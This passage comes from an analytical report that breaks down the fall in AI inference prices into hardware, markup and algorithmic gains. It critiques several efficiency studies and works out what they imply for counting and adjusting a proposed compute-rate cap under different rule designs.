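| Manufacturing cost per chip | +3.7% | −15% |
| Markup | −5.8% | 24% |
| Quality-adjusted price | −24.4% | 100% |

Treating the entire price decline as technical progress would have overstated the rate of progress by almost a third. Aizcorbe also found that the markup fell at the same pace before and after 1995, when price declines sped up, so changes in the markup did not cause the acceleration.

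Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2008), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, extended the method to memory chips and to later years. They found that changes in both markups and costs contributed to swings in prices. Quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell 63% a year from 1994 to 2001, but only about 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. Changes in Intel's markup lowered prices by about 5 percentage points a year in the first period and raised them by about 11 in the second. Over the decade to 2005, Intel's manufacturing cost per transistor on its leading chips fell at a fairly steady 35% a year. In their view, the slower price declines after 2001 did not reflect slower technological progress.

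These studies relied on data that outsiders don't have for most AI models. An industry research firm supplied Aizcorbe with quarterly shipments of each Intel chip, prices adjusted for volume discounts, and estimates of manufacturing cost. The later paper added Intel's and Micron's annual accounts and the number of transistors on each chip. The equivalent for AI would be several years of data on each model's token sales, prices after discounts, and serving cost. DeepSeek disclosed token counts and costs for a single day, but not its actual revenue.

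The prices of chips already on sale became a poor guide to how fast chip prices were falling. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017), in *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, found that Intel cut the posted price of every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 within a year of launch, but did so for only about 20% of those introduced after 2009. The official US price index, which followed the prices of existing chips, fell just 6% a year from 2009 to 2013, while an index that compared chips of different ages by their measured performance fell 42% a year.

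Zhu's data show a similar gap in AI prices, with models already on sale becoming cheaper far more slowly than the market as a whole. Byrne and colleagues could not tell whether Intel had started holding its prices steady or whether large customers were getting discounts that the posted prices didn't show. The same doubt applies to a closed AI model whose list price never changes.

### How far margin cuts can go

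Gundlach and colleagues point out that price cuts from competition stop once the price reaches the competitive level, while innovation could continue for longer. A provider that charges 6.5 times its cost can cut its price by at most a factor of 6.5 without selling at a loss. It can go lower for a while, but someone has to cover the losses.

This limits how much of a long decline markup can explain. If prices fell 10x in one year and a markup of 6.5 disappeared, the markup would account for 81% of the decline on a log scale. If prices fell 10x a year for three years, its share would be 27%. At 5x a year for three years, it would be 39%. A higher starting markup raises these shares, and o1's may have been much higher than 6.5.

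Du's price-quality index rose 4.1x during 2024 but only 3.5% over the following year, which may be because providers had already given up most of their spare margin. But *The Price of Progress* found prices still falling fast through November 2025, so Du's rough quality score may have missed some of the later progress.

Margins can also recover each time a company reaches a new level of capability. Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first provider to reach a score can charge a premium. If so, a price trend averaged over many new scores will keep including the later cuts in markup, even if the markup on older capabilities has already gone.

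## Studies that divide the decline among its causes

*The Price of Progress* is the most detailed attempt to split the fall in AI prices among its causes. Gundlach and colleagues measured how fast the price of a fixed score fell, used open-weight models to estimate the effect of competition, and divided what was left by a hardware trend. They call the remainder algorithmic progress and put it at about 3x a year. They derived this figure from prices, and several steps of the method are open to doubt, so it may differ from the yearly fall in operations per answer.

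### Splitting a price trend

The price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, Gundlach and colleagues took the lowest input and output prices that any provider offered, using archived copies of the Artificial Analysis website. They multiplied those prices by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's benchmark runs. Each time a model's price changed, they recorded the new price as a separate observation. The GPQA-Diamond sample is the largest, with 138 observations of 93 models. The other two tests are AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, and SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software-engineering issues, which has only 21 observations of 19 models.

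They then fitted the same equation to each benchmark:

**log(price of the run) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × time**

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 50% to 73% counts as much as one from 73% to 88%. Because the equation controls for the score, b₂ is the yearly change in log price between models with the same score. With natural logarithms, a b₂ of −1.67 means the price falls by a factor of e^1.67, or 5.3, each year.

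The main results cover only the price-performance leaders. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model if an earlier one had scored higher for less money. They ran the equation on all the leaders and then on the open-weight leaders alone. Any company with chips can host an open-weight model, so they expect hosts to charge little more than cost. On that assumption, the open-weight trend measures falling costs, and any faster decline across the whole market measures shrinking markups. They then took a hardware trend out of the open-weight figure:

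| Annual factor (90% interval) | GPQA-Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All leaders | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Open-weight leaders | 4.6x (2.2 to 9.6) | 4.7x (1.9 to 11.3) |
| Open-weight leaders, after hardware | 3.2x (1.5 to 6.8) | 3.3x (1.4 to 7.9) |

Dividing each row by the next gives the factor for each cause, and the logarithms give its share:

| Cause | GPQA-Diamond factor | Log share | AIME factor | Log share |
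|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.15x | 9% | 2.49x | 37% |
| Hardware | 1.43x | 21% | 1.43x | 15% |
| Technique (the residual) | 3.22x | 70% | 3.28x | 48% |
| Total | 5.3x | 100% | 11.7x | 100% |

The residual is almost the same on both tests, but it accounts for 70% of the decline on GPQA-Diamond and 48% on AIME because prices fell more than twice as fast on AIME. Applying the 70% share to the AIME price trend would give a residual of 5.6x a year, which is far too high.

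The SWE-bench Verified results can't be used to divide the decline among its causes. The price of a fixed score fell 4.7x a year among the leading models, but the 90% interval runs from 0.7x to 32x, so the data are consistent with both no decline and a very large one. Almost every model Epoch AI tested on the benchmark was closed, so there were too few open models for a comparison.

The competition share is much less certain than the table suggests. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two samples as independent, puts the competition factor between 0.4x and 3.4x on GPQA-Diamond and between 0.8x and 8.2x on AIME. Both ranges include 1x, which would mean competition had no effect. The true ranges are probably somewhat narrower, since the two samples share many models. The paper's text also describes the competition factor as the trend for closed models divided by the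 trend for open-weight ones, but its tables give only the trend for all models together. If prices fell faster for closed models alone than for all models together, the competition factor is too low.

### The hardware correction

Gundlach and colleagues took their hardware trend from Epoch AI, which estimated that performance per dollar rises 30% a year. Correcting for that trend means dividing each open-weight factor by 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues instead described the trend as a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a fixed level of performance and multiplied each factor by 0.7, which is the same as dividing it by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 raises the residual to 3.5x on GPQA-Diamond and 3.6x on AIME.

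The result changes more if a newer hardware estimate replaces the old one. Epoch AI's figures from chip sales give these alternatives:

| Assumed yearly gain in performance per dollar | Residual, GPQA-Diamond | Residual, AIME | Log share, GPQA-Diamond | Log share, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30x: the older trend, applied correctly | 3.5x | 3.6x | 76% | 52% |
| 1.43x: the correction in the paper | 3.2x | 3.3x | 70% | 48% |
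| 1.49x: chips sold from 2023 to 2025 | 3.1x | 3.1x | 68% | 47% |
| 1.66x: top of the 90% interval for those sales | 2.8x | 2.8x | 61% | 42% |
| 1.91x: chips bought in 2025 against 2024 | 2.4x | 2.5x | 53% | 36% |

The last row is an extreme case, because providers keep older chips in service for years. The mistaken correction happens to be close to the newer estimate, so the mistake matters little. Every residual in the table is also well within the published interval of 1.5x to 6.8x.

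A larger problem is that the hardware trend measures rated operations per dollar and leaves out memory. Dividing the price decline by this trend leaves any gain from faster memory and links in the residual, where it looks like better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that each unit of rated capacity could serve about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, which suggests that this gain can be large. It published that estimate a year after the price data end, so the size of the effect in 2024 and 2025 is unknown.

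In their 2025 LessWrong post, Gundlach and colleagues avoided having to correct for hardware by comparing old and new models at prices from May and July 2025, when every host could use the same chips. Their estimates from the same data varied widely with the method, which matters far more than the choice of hardware trend. When they sorted open-weight models into bands by MMLU-Pro score and followed the cheapest model in each band, prices fell 7x to 28x a year, with a geometric mean of 11.8x. When they fitted one regression to all the open-weight models with scores between 40% and 70%, prices fell only about 3x to 4x a year.

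The higher figure may be inflated. Gundlach and colleagues later noticed that some old models had become more expensive, which they attribute to cheap hosts dropping them. Comparing prices on a single recent date would then overstate both what old models cost when they were current and how steeply prices fell.

### Leaders and ordinary models

The open-weight trend depends heavily on the restriction to price-performance leaders. Without it, the price of a fixed score fell only 1.2x a year on GPQA-Diamond and 2.7x on AIME. Correcting for hardware reduces these rates to 0.85x (interval 0.4x to 1.7x) and 1.9x (1.0x to 3.6x). The 0.85x estimate means that, after allowing for cheaper chips, the typical open-weight model cost more to run than one with the same score a year earlier.

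Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers build many models for other purposes, such as speed or skills that these benchmarks don't test, which seems plausible. The most efficient models are also the right sample for assessing a compute-rate cap, since an operator limited by the cap would choose among them.

But including only leaders produces some of the measured decline. A new model enters the sample only if it beats the earlier ones on score or price. If prices at a given score merely fluctuated around a fixed level, the record low would still fall over time, because some new models would happen to be priced below it. The regression would then show progress even though the typical price had not changed.

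Another choice in the method pushes the estimate the other way. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted the equation in reverse, with score as the outcome, to estimate how fast scores rise at constant cost. Rearranging that fit gives a second estimate of the price decline at a fixed score, about 16x a year on GPQA-Diamond and 29x on AIME. These figures assume the paper's logarithms are base 10, which roughly reproduces its main results. The estimates differ because the main equation treats scatter in the data as noise in prices, while the reversed one treats it as noise in scores. Prices and scores are both noisy, so the true rate probably lies between the two estimates. The paper gives no reversed fit for open-weight models alone, so this check applies to the total decline and not to the residual.

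The rate of decline also varies with capability. Within bands of GPQA-Diamond scores, prices fell 31x a year in the highest band and 1.7x in the lowest. Comparisons over short periods can show even steeper declines. In the AIME data, a model on a $0.10 budget matched what a $1.00 model had done about three months earlier, a 10x fall in one quarter, while the regression gives 11.7x for a year.

These falls are compatible with the 3x to 18x annual rise in the cost of running the record-holding model. If the price of inference falls 10x but the next point of accuracy takes 100x more inference, the best available score still costs 10x more.

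The share of progress that came from this extra spending varies by test. On GPQA-Diamond, models below a fixed price per run have almost stopped improving. On AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the best models improved only 14% and 12% faster than the cost-adjusted rate. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers, helped more on those two tests without directly raising the cost of each answer.

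### Open-weight prices and the cost of serving

The argument for a 3x residual depends on the lowest price for an open-weight model being close to the cost of serving it. A reader of the LessWrong post questioned this assumption. The authors replied that many providers probably set prices for fast service, and that using the lowest price for each model should reduce the problem.

Hosts' markup over cost affects the price trend only if it changes. Suppose hosts charged twice their cost in April 2024 and 1.2 times their cost in November 2025. The shrinking markup would have lowered prices by 1.38x a year, and other causes would account for only 2.3x of the 3.2x residual. If hosts instead sold at a loss at first to win customers and later stopped, the residual would understate the other causes. Nobody has published the data on hosts' costs that would show which happened.

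The gap between the two trends may not measure competition either. Gundlach and colleagues argue that open-weight models trail closed ones by a few months to a year, so technical progress in both should run at about the same rate. That holds if the lag is constant, but closed developers may have improved faster for a time, for example by learning earlier how to train models that reason well about mathematics. That would widen the gap on AIME without any change in markups, and part of the 37% attributed to competition would come from technical progress.

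The evidence of competition is better in the middle band of GPQA-Diamond scores, from 40% to 60%. Closed models in that band suddenly became much cheaper, but open-weight models did not. A technical advance that any developer could copy would probably have lowered prices in both groups.

### What the residual contains

The 2026 paper defines algorithmic progress in inference as the fall in the number of operations needed to do a given task. The earlier post is more cautious. It says the estimate can include innovations that "do not strictly save FLOPS", such as quantisation and better scheduling, and that large providers may also benefit from economies of scale. These gains lower the price of an answer without changing the number of operations needed to produce it.

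Two parts of the residual, smaller active parameter counts and shorter answers, do reduce the number of operations. Gundlach and colleagues think the smallest number of active parameters needed to reach a given score is a better measure of progress in reducing operations than price, but their main estimates use prices.

Du leaves far more in the residual. Du attributes 103.7% of the fall in the cost of inference to total factor productivity and −0.9% to GPU hardware. Total factor productivity is the economists' name for a residual, and comes from growth accounting, a method that Robert Solow introduced in 1957. An economist writes output as

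**output = A × f(capital, labour, energy)**

and measures how fast output and each input grow. Whatever growth the inputs don't explain goes into A. In Du's version, capital is GPU hardware, labour is engineering effort, and A stands for advances such as mixtures of experts, quantisation and speculative decoding.

When the data are prices, A also includes changes in markup. If a provider halves its price while its chips, staff and electricity stay the same, the whole fall is counted in A. Du has price records but no data on providers' costs. Du's discussion lists competitive pressure, along with model design and software, among the forces that lowered prices, but the conclusion credits the whole residual to software and model design.

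According to Du, reasoning models cost 83 times as much as other models in the third quarter of 2024 and half as much as other models in the first quarter of 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. If the premium came from market power, as Du argues, its disappearance was a fall in markup, and any price-based residual covering those months would include that fall in technology's contribution.

The paper doesn't show how Du arrived at the two shares. They appear in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusion, but no results section or table gives the calculation, the period it covers or the measure of hardware. Du says a separate replication package reproduces every result. The shares add up to 102.8%, so other inputs must account for about −2.8%.

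A hardware contribution of about zero is hard to believe. Du's headline decline is 600x, from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. If performance per dollar rose 30% a year, hardware improved 3.4x over those 56 months, which accounts for 19% of the decline on a log scale. A study could get a figure near zero by tracking the price of a chip and ignoring how much faster each new chip is, but the residual would then include the hardware gains.

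Du identifies the mixture-of-experts design as the core mechanism. But even the full 18x gap between DeepSeek-V3's total and active weights would explain only 45% of a 600x decline, measured on a log scale.

Du's other productivity figures are inconsistent. The index of quality relative to price rose 2.1x, 4.1x and 1.04x over three successive intervals from early 2023 to late 2025, or about 9x in total. For the same period, Du reports a 99.3% fall in cost at equivalent quality, or about 143x. The 103.7% is best read as meaning that Du's measured inputs explain none of the price decline, not as a measure of how much arithmetic an answer takes.

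### Energy per prompt at Google

Studies of energy avoid the markup problem, because the price a provider charges doesn't affect how much electricity an answer uses. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), Elsworth, Huang and colleagues used Google's internal monitoring data to measure the energy used to answer text prompts in the Gemini app. They included the energy used by the AI chips, the host computers' processors and memory, idle machines that Google keeps ready, and data-centre overhead such as cooling.

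By this measure, the median prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours, 33x less than a year earlier. Elsworth and colleagues attribute 23x to model improvements and 1.4x to better use of machines. These multiply to about 32x, and rounding probably explains the difference from 33x. On a log scale, model improvements account for about 90% of the decline and machine use for about 10%.

The emissions figures suggest that machine time per prompt fell by about the same factor. Emissions from making the machines and from Google's own direct sources fell 36x per prompt, which Elsworth and colleagues attribute to fewer machine-hours per prompt.

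The split has no separate term for hardware. Elsworth and colleagues credit the whole 33x to software, yet their list of likely causes includes Google's custom chips, along with mixtures of experts, quantisation, speculative decoding, a better compiler and small models distilled from larger ones. They give no figure for any of these over the year. If newer chips had cut energy per operation by 1.4x, in line with the trend for leading chips, and the model term includes that gain, the rest of the term would be about 16x. Some of that remaining gain, such as the part from quantisation and speculative decoding, would still not come from reducing the number of operations.

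Elsworth and colleagues' method of calculating the median also makes the 33x hard to interpret. They rank the models behind the app by average energy per prompt, find the model that serves the middle prompt in that ranking, and use that model's average as the figure for the median prompt. They prefer this to an average over all prompts because a small number of prompts use a great deal of energy, and their share varies over time.

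A modest shift of prompts between models can therefore move the median a long way. Imagine an app with two models, a small one that uses 0.2 watt-hours per prompt and a large one that uses 2:

| | Small model's share of prompts | Large model's share | Median | Average over all prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45% | 55% | 2.0 Wh | 1.19 Wh |
| After | 55% | 45% | 0.2 Wh | 1.01 Wh |

The median falls 10x and the average only 1.2x, although neither model has become more efficient. Elsworth and colleagues don't say how much of the 33x came from shifts like this. They list Google's introduction of smaller models built for serving among the causes, so the effect may be large.

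The study also doesn't hold capability fixed, since the prompts, the models and the quality of the answers all changed over the year. The 33x figure understates the gain at constant quality if the answers improved, but overstates it if Google moved routine questions to weaker models. The figures describe the change in energy use of a typical Gemini prompt, and they can't be converted into a rate of change in the operations needed to reach a fixed score.

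### Accuracy per watt on local machines

A group led from Stanford University did separate models from hardware, for models small enough to run on a laptop or workstation. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, tested models on about a million chat and reasoning questions, one question at a time, and divided average accuracy by average power. In open-ended chat, an answer counted as correct if a judging model rated it at least as good as the answer from a much larger model. They compared the best local model and chip of each year:

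| Year | Model and chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied average power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral-8x7B on an Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on an Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | GPT-OSS-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide the 5.3x rise in accuracy per watt over the two years into 3.1x from models and 1.7x from hardware. The table shows that the model factor is the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3%, and the hardware factor is the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts. The model factor therefore does not measure operations.

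The division changes if efficiency is measured by energy instead of power. Energy is power multiplied by time, so at the same power, a chip that finishes sooner uses less energy. Saad-Falcon and colleagues divide an 18x rise in accuracy per joule into 3.1x from models and 5.9x from hardware. On a log scale, models account for 39% of the gain per joule, compared with 68% of the gain per watt, for the same models and chips.

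If the 5.9x is the fall in energy per question, it isn't purely a hardware gain either, because a model that needs fewer operations finishes sooner and so uses less energy. Mixtral-8x7B and GPT-OSS-120B are both mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their weights for each token (about 12.9 billion parameters in Mixtral's case). Any saving from a leaner model would then be counted as a hardware gain, whereas a price study counts unmeasured hardware gains as algorithmic.

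Measuring one question at a time also leaves out much of what commercial providers do. In the same study, processing 64 questions together on a data-centre chip gave 11x to 20x more accuracy per joule than processing them singly, and each step down in precision cut energy use by a factor of 3 to 3.5. Each effect was at least as large as the models' total contribution over two years.

Accuracy is a poor measure of continuing progress because it can't exceed 100%. From 71.3%, the model term could grow by at most another 1.4x, even if the models kept getting much cheaper to run.

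Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured their 3.1x gain over two years, so it comes to about 1.8x a year, and it reflects improved accuracy, not lower cost at a fixed score. Gundlach and colleagues cite the 3.1x as support for their own estimate of about 3x a year, but the two figures agree only by coincidence.

### How far the estimates differ

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed a single rate of efficiency progress. The paper models whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating their own development without more chips, and the answer depends on how quickly each chip can do more research work. Tadepalli found that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude and combined four of them:

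| What the estimate measures | Log points per year | Annual factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of open-weight models at a fixed GPQA-Diamond score, after hardware | 1.17 | 3.2x | 1/2 |
| Computation to train a language model to fixed performance, 2012 to 2023 | 0.99 | 2.7x | 1/6 |
| Computation to train an image classifier to fixed performance | 0.92 | 2.5x | 1/6 |
| Training innovations that work equally well at any scale, 2012 to 2023 | 0.09 | 1.1x | 1/6 |
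| Weighted average | 0.92 | 2.5x | |

The very low figure comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. It accounted for a 6,930x gain in training efficiency over eleven years, but 2,700x came from changes whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run. The changes that help at any scale contributed only about 2.6x, or 1.1x a year. Whether this is a fair estimate of efficiency progress depends on whether improvements that need scale should count, and modern models train at very large scale.

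Only the GPQA-Diamond estimate concerns running a model. The other three concern training, and Tadepalli uses them because the inference estimate is based on a small set of open-weight models over a short period. But training efficiency isn't a reliable guide to operations per answer. If a developer trains the same model with less computation, the finished model still does as much arithmetic on each token.

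Developers can also cut the computation needed for each answer by training small models for longer and by distillation. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training can reduce inference computation to about a tenth. This would make a compute-rate cap less restrictive, but an estimate of training efficiency wouldn't show it as progress.

Tadepalli describes the 3.2x as a decline in the computation needed for inference, but Gundlach and colleagues infer it from prices, so it still includes the effects of hosts' markups, quantisation and better scheduling. Tadepalli also gives the hardware component as about 1.3x a year, though the 3.2x comes from dividing by 1.43. Dividing by 1.3 instead would give 3.5x and raise the weighted average only from 2.5x to 2.6x, so this error matters much less than the choice of sources.

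Tadepalli runs the model with rates from 0.42 to 2.02 log points a year, or about 1.5x to 7.5x, to reflect the disagreement. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the modelled acceleration occurs, more than knowing the other five inputs together would.

None of the five studies counts the operations behind an answer at a fixed score. The terms that they or their readers treat as algorithmic progress contain quite different things:

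| Study | Method | Unit | Result | Contents of the "algorithmic" term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Regression of price on score and time, with open-weight models as the control and a hardware trend divided out | Price of a benchmark run at a fixed score | Total of 5.3x or 11.7x a year, with a residual of 3.2x or 3.3x | Fewer active parameters, shorter answers, quantisation, fuller use of chips, changes in hosts' markups, and hardware gains that the trend misses |
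| Du | Growth accounting | Token prices | Residual 103.7% of the decline, hardware −0.9% | Everything that the measured inputs don't explain, including markups |
| Elsworth and colleagues | Metering of Google's own machines | Energy per median prompt | 33x in a year: 23x from models and 1.4x from machine use | Model design, smaller models, quantisation, speculative decoding, possibly newer chips, and shifts of prompts between models |
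| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Tests of each year's best local model and chip | Accuracy per watt or per joule | 5.3x per watt or 18x per joule, with 3.1x from models in both | Higher accuracy only |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four published rates | Log points per year | 0.92, or 2.5x a year | Half the price residual of Gundlach and colleagues, half gains in training efficiency |

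## How much of the decline a compute-rate cap registers

How much a price decline loosens a compute-rate cap depends on what the cap counts. Reducing the operations needed per answer loosens every kind of cap. Using chips more fully loosens only a cap on installed capacity, and quantisation mainly loosens caps that weight each operation by its number of bits. Cheaper chips and lower markups do not loosen any of these caps.

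### What existing rules and proposals count

Aguirre counts compute with a "compute causal graph", which contains every computation whose result could have changed a given output. The graph includes training, but training adds the same amount to the totals for successive outputs, so it cancels out of the rate and leaves only the operations executed for the new output. He would count any computation unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect, so drafts that a reasoning model writes and abandons count, and wrong guesses in speculative decoding probably do too.

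The definition doesn't specify whose outputs form the series. In Epoch AI's example of a rack serving Kimi K2.6, a customer who receives 35 tokens a second uses about 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s, less than a millionth of the cap. All the customers of a large cluster together could reach it. Aguirre approximates the rate by the speed of the whole cluster, which suggests he means all customers' outputs. But separate customers' requests don't affect one another, so a provider could argue from the causal test that each request is a separate system. The cap would then restrict only work that shares results, such as a large group of agents exchanging messages. The figures below treat the whole cluster as one system.

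The proposal also bases a rule on installed capacity. Chips in any closely linked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would need regular permission to keep computing, however busy they were, and their owners would report how much computation the chips actually performed.

Aguirre suggests that one way to impose a speed limit is to limit the size of a cluster, which manufacturers could do by building each chip to connect only with chips on an approved list. This limit loosens whenever chips get faster. A cluster of 10,000 B200s can perform about 10^20 four-bit operations a second, but the same number of GB300s can perform 1.5 × 10^20. Another tool would license a set amount of inference at a time, measured in hours, FLOP or tokens. An hourly licence would have much the same effect as limiting the number of chips. A token licence would ignore the model's size, so an operator would have a reason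 to serve the largest model it could.

The European Commission (2025) describes two ways to count operations in its guidelines for the EU's AI Act. Both are for training, but a regulator could adapt them to inference. The hardware-based approach is:

**C = N × L × H × U**

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of chips, L the seconds of use, H each chip's peak speed and U the average utilisation. Dividing C by L gives the rate N × H × U. This rate counts executed operations if the operator measures U, and installed capacity if the rule leaves U out.

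Using an assumed value for U falls between counting installed capacity and measuring executed operations. Both of the Commission's worked examples for this approach set U at 50%. A provider that used 50% for a rack running at 11% would report 4.5 times as many operations as it executed. An assumed U also doesn't change when better software raises the true figure, so a cap on the reported rate would loosen in the same way as a cap on installed capacity.

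The architecture-based approach multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass. For some large dense models, the European Commission approximates this as 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The inference equivalent is 2P per token, because running a model skips adjusting the weights, which takes two thirds of the work in training. The count does not depend on the chips used. It would leave out the wrong guesses in speculative decoding, so an operator would no longer have a reason to switch the technique off.

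The formula is inaccurate for many current services. Applied to all of DeepSeek-V3's weights, it would give 18 times the operations done with the active weights. It also leaves out attention, which makes up about two thirds of the arithmetic for Llama 3.1 70B with 100,000 tokens of context. The guidelines treat attention as negligible if a model has far more parameters than a twelfth of the tokens in its context, which is true of any commercial language model.

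The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision. They also accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. That error is small compared with the trend, since operations at fixed capability would fall by 30% in less than four months if they fell 3.2x a year.

US export controls rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it processes. According to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of 15,832, which is its 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second times 16. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800, or 1,300 times 16. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) lets exporters apply to send chips to China and Macau without a presumption of denial if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

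The bandwidth condition covers memory's limit on how fast a chip can write answers, which TPP leaves out. Exporters must also state the total TPP of the AI chips in each licence application, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. The US government therefore already collects bit-weighted totals, though these cover shipments, not working clusters.

### Which causes loosen which cap

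The table shows how each cause of the price decline relates to three kinds of cap. The installed-capacity column assumes that the rule rates each chip at its speed in the number format the operator uses.

| Cause of the price decline | Cap on executed operations | Cap on installed capacity | Cap on installed capacity weighted by bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer tokens per task | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |
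| Fewer executed operations per token | Loosens | Loosens | Loosens |
| Higher utilisation from batching, better kernels or faster memory | No effect | Loosens | Loosens |
| Speculative decoding | Tightens by roughly a tenth | Loosens by up to 1.6x to 2x | Loosens by up to 1.6x to 2x |
| Quantisation from eight bits to four | No effect | No effect | Loosens by up to 2x |
| Cheaper chips of the same speed | No effect | No effect | No effect |
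| Lower markup | No effect | No effect | No effect |

Quantisation needs the most careful rule. When an operator at the cap on installed capacity moves from eight-bit to four-bit numbers, its chips perform twice as many operations a second. If the rule rates them at the new speed, the operator must switch half of them off, so its output stays the same. If the rule gives each chip one permanent rating, the operator keeps all its chips and doubles its output, as it would under a cap weighted by bits.

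Aguirre's conversion of 1,000 H100s into 100 B200s works only if the H100s are rated on 16-bit numbers and the B200s on four-bit numbers. Weighted by bits, the 100 B200s have about a quarter of the capacity of the 1,000 H100s. A law that set a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s without naming a number format would leave that factor of four to whoever interpreted it.

### Three years at the measured rates

Over three years, the annual factors that Gundlach and colleagues estimate for the price of a fixed score compound to very different totals:

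| | GPQA-Diamond, per year | GPQA-Diamond, three years | AIME, per year | AIME, three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price, all leading models | 5.3x | 150x | 11.7x | 1,590x |
| Price, open-weight leaders | 4.6x | 97x | 4.7x | 103x |
| Residual after hardware | 3.2x | 33x | 3.3x | 35x |
| 90% interval for the residual | 1.5x to 6.8x | 3.6x to 308x | 1.4x to 7.9x | 2.5x to 491x |

Suppose an agency wanted to keep the effect of a 10^20 FLOP/s cap constant, and the residual measured the fall in operations exactly. After three years, the agency would lower the cap to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or roughly 300 B200s. If it used the price trend instead, it would lower the cap to 6.7 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 67 B200s, on the GPQA-Diamond figures and to about six B200s on the AIME figures. The price trend would therefore make the cap 4.5 times too tight on GPQA-Diamond and 45 times too tight on AIME, although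 the two residuals are almost the same.

The interval for the residual is a bigger problem than the choice of test. On GPQA-Diamond, it would support a new cap anywhere from 3.3 × 10^17 to 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, a range of more than 80x.

A constant rate is also doubtful, because the data cover only 19 months and prices fell much faster at high GPQA-Diamond scores than at low ones. A score near the top today will be ordinary in three years, so the price of reaching it will probably be falling more slowly by then. The number of operations needed may follow the same pattern, though part of the early price decline is likely due to falling markup.

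### The residual and the fall in operations

The residual can be too high or too low as a measure of operations, because it is itself a product:

**residual = fall in operations × gain in utilisation × gain from lower precision × fall in hosts' markup × error in the hardware trend**

The last four factors bias the residual in different directions. Better kernels, faster memory, quantisation and speculative decoding make it too high, because they lower the price without reducing the number of operations.

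Other changes make it too low, such as hosts no longer pricing below cost. Models may also have become harder to serve efficiently. A mixture-of-experts model does little arithmetic per token but needs all its weights in memory, so switching to one may cut a host's costs by less than it cuts the arithmetic. If hosts kept older chips for longer than the hardware trend implies, the correction for hardware removed too much.

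The next table shows how much such causes could change the answer, starting from the GPQA-Diamond residual of 3.2x a year. The 1.5x software gain matches the slower MLPerf results for Llama 3.1 405B. The other inputs are invented, and the changes in markup and model type occur over the 19 months of the data.

| Assumption | Fall in operations per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|
| The residual contains only operations | 3.2x | 33x |
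| Better software raised output per chip 1.5x a year | 2.1x | 10x |
| Better software, and hosts' markup fell from 2 to 1.2 | 1.6x | 3.8x |
| Hosts charged 80% of their cost at first and 100% at the end | 3.7x | 51x |
| Utilisation fell from 45% to 30% as hosts moved to mixtures of experts | 4.2x | 72x |

More of the known effects inflate the residual than shrink it. The measured gains from software and quantisation are large, while nobody has shown that hosts' margins rose or that their utilisation fell. Operations are therefore probably falling by less than 3.2x a year, but the evidence doesn't rule out a faster fall.

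The residual is a better guide to a cap on installed capacity weighted by bits. Higher utilisation and lower precision also loosen that kind of cap, so they belong in the estimate. Only changes in hosts' markup and errors in the hardware trend would still need removing. An agency that used 3.2x for both caps would probably tighten the cap on executed operations too much.

### The cap in tokens

The GB200 rack in Epoch AI's model is rated at 7.2 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second, so a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on installed capacity would allow about 139 racks. At 400,000 output tokens a second each, they would generate about 56 million output tokens a second and process eight times as many input tokens. At 35 tokens a second per person, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest acceptable speed, the racks could serve about 1.6 million people at once.

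The cap would not limit AI use as a whole. By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold enough GB200 and GB300 chips to fill 48,000 such racks, with a combined rated speed about 420 times the cap.

If the rule counted executed operations, the same model could produce more tokens under the cap. Each output token, with its share of the prompt, takes about 0.8 trillion operations, so the cap would allow about 125 million output tokens a second. The operator would need 309 racks to produce them at 45% utilisation.

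The numbers change as follows when one thing changes at a time:

| Change | Output tokens per second, executed operations | Output tokens per second, installed capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 125 million | 56 million |
| Operations per answer fall 3x | 375 million | 167 million |
| Utilisation rises from 45% to 60% | 125 million | 74 million |
| Utilisation is only 11%, as in the slower benchmark result | 125 million | 14 million |
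| Chips cost half as much | 125 million | 56 million |
| Markup halves | 125 million | 56 million |

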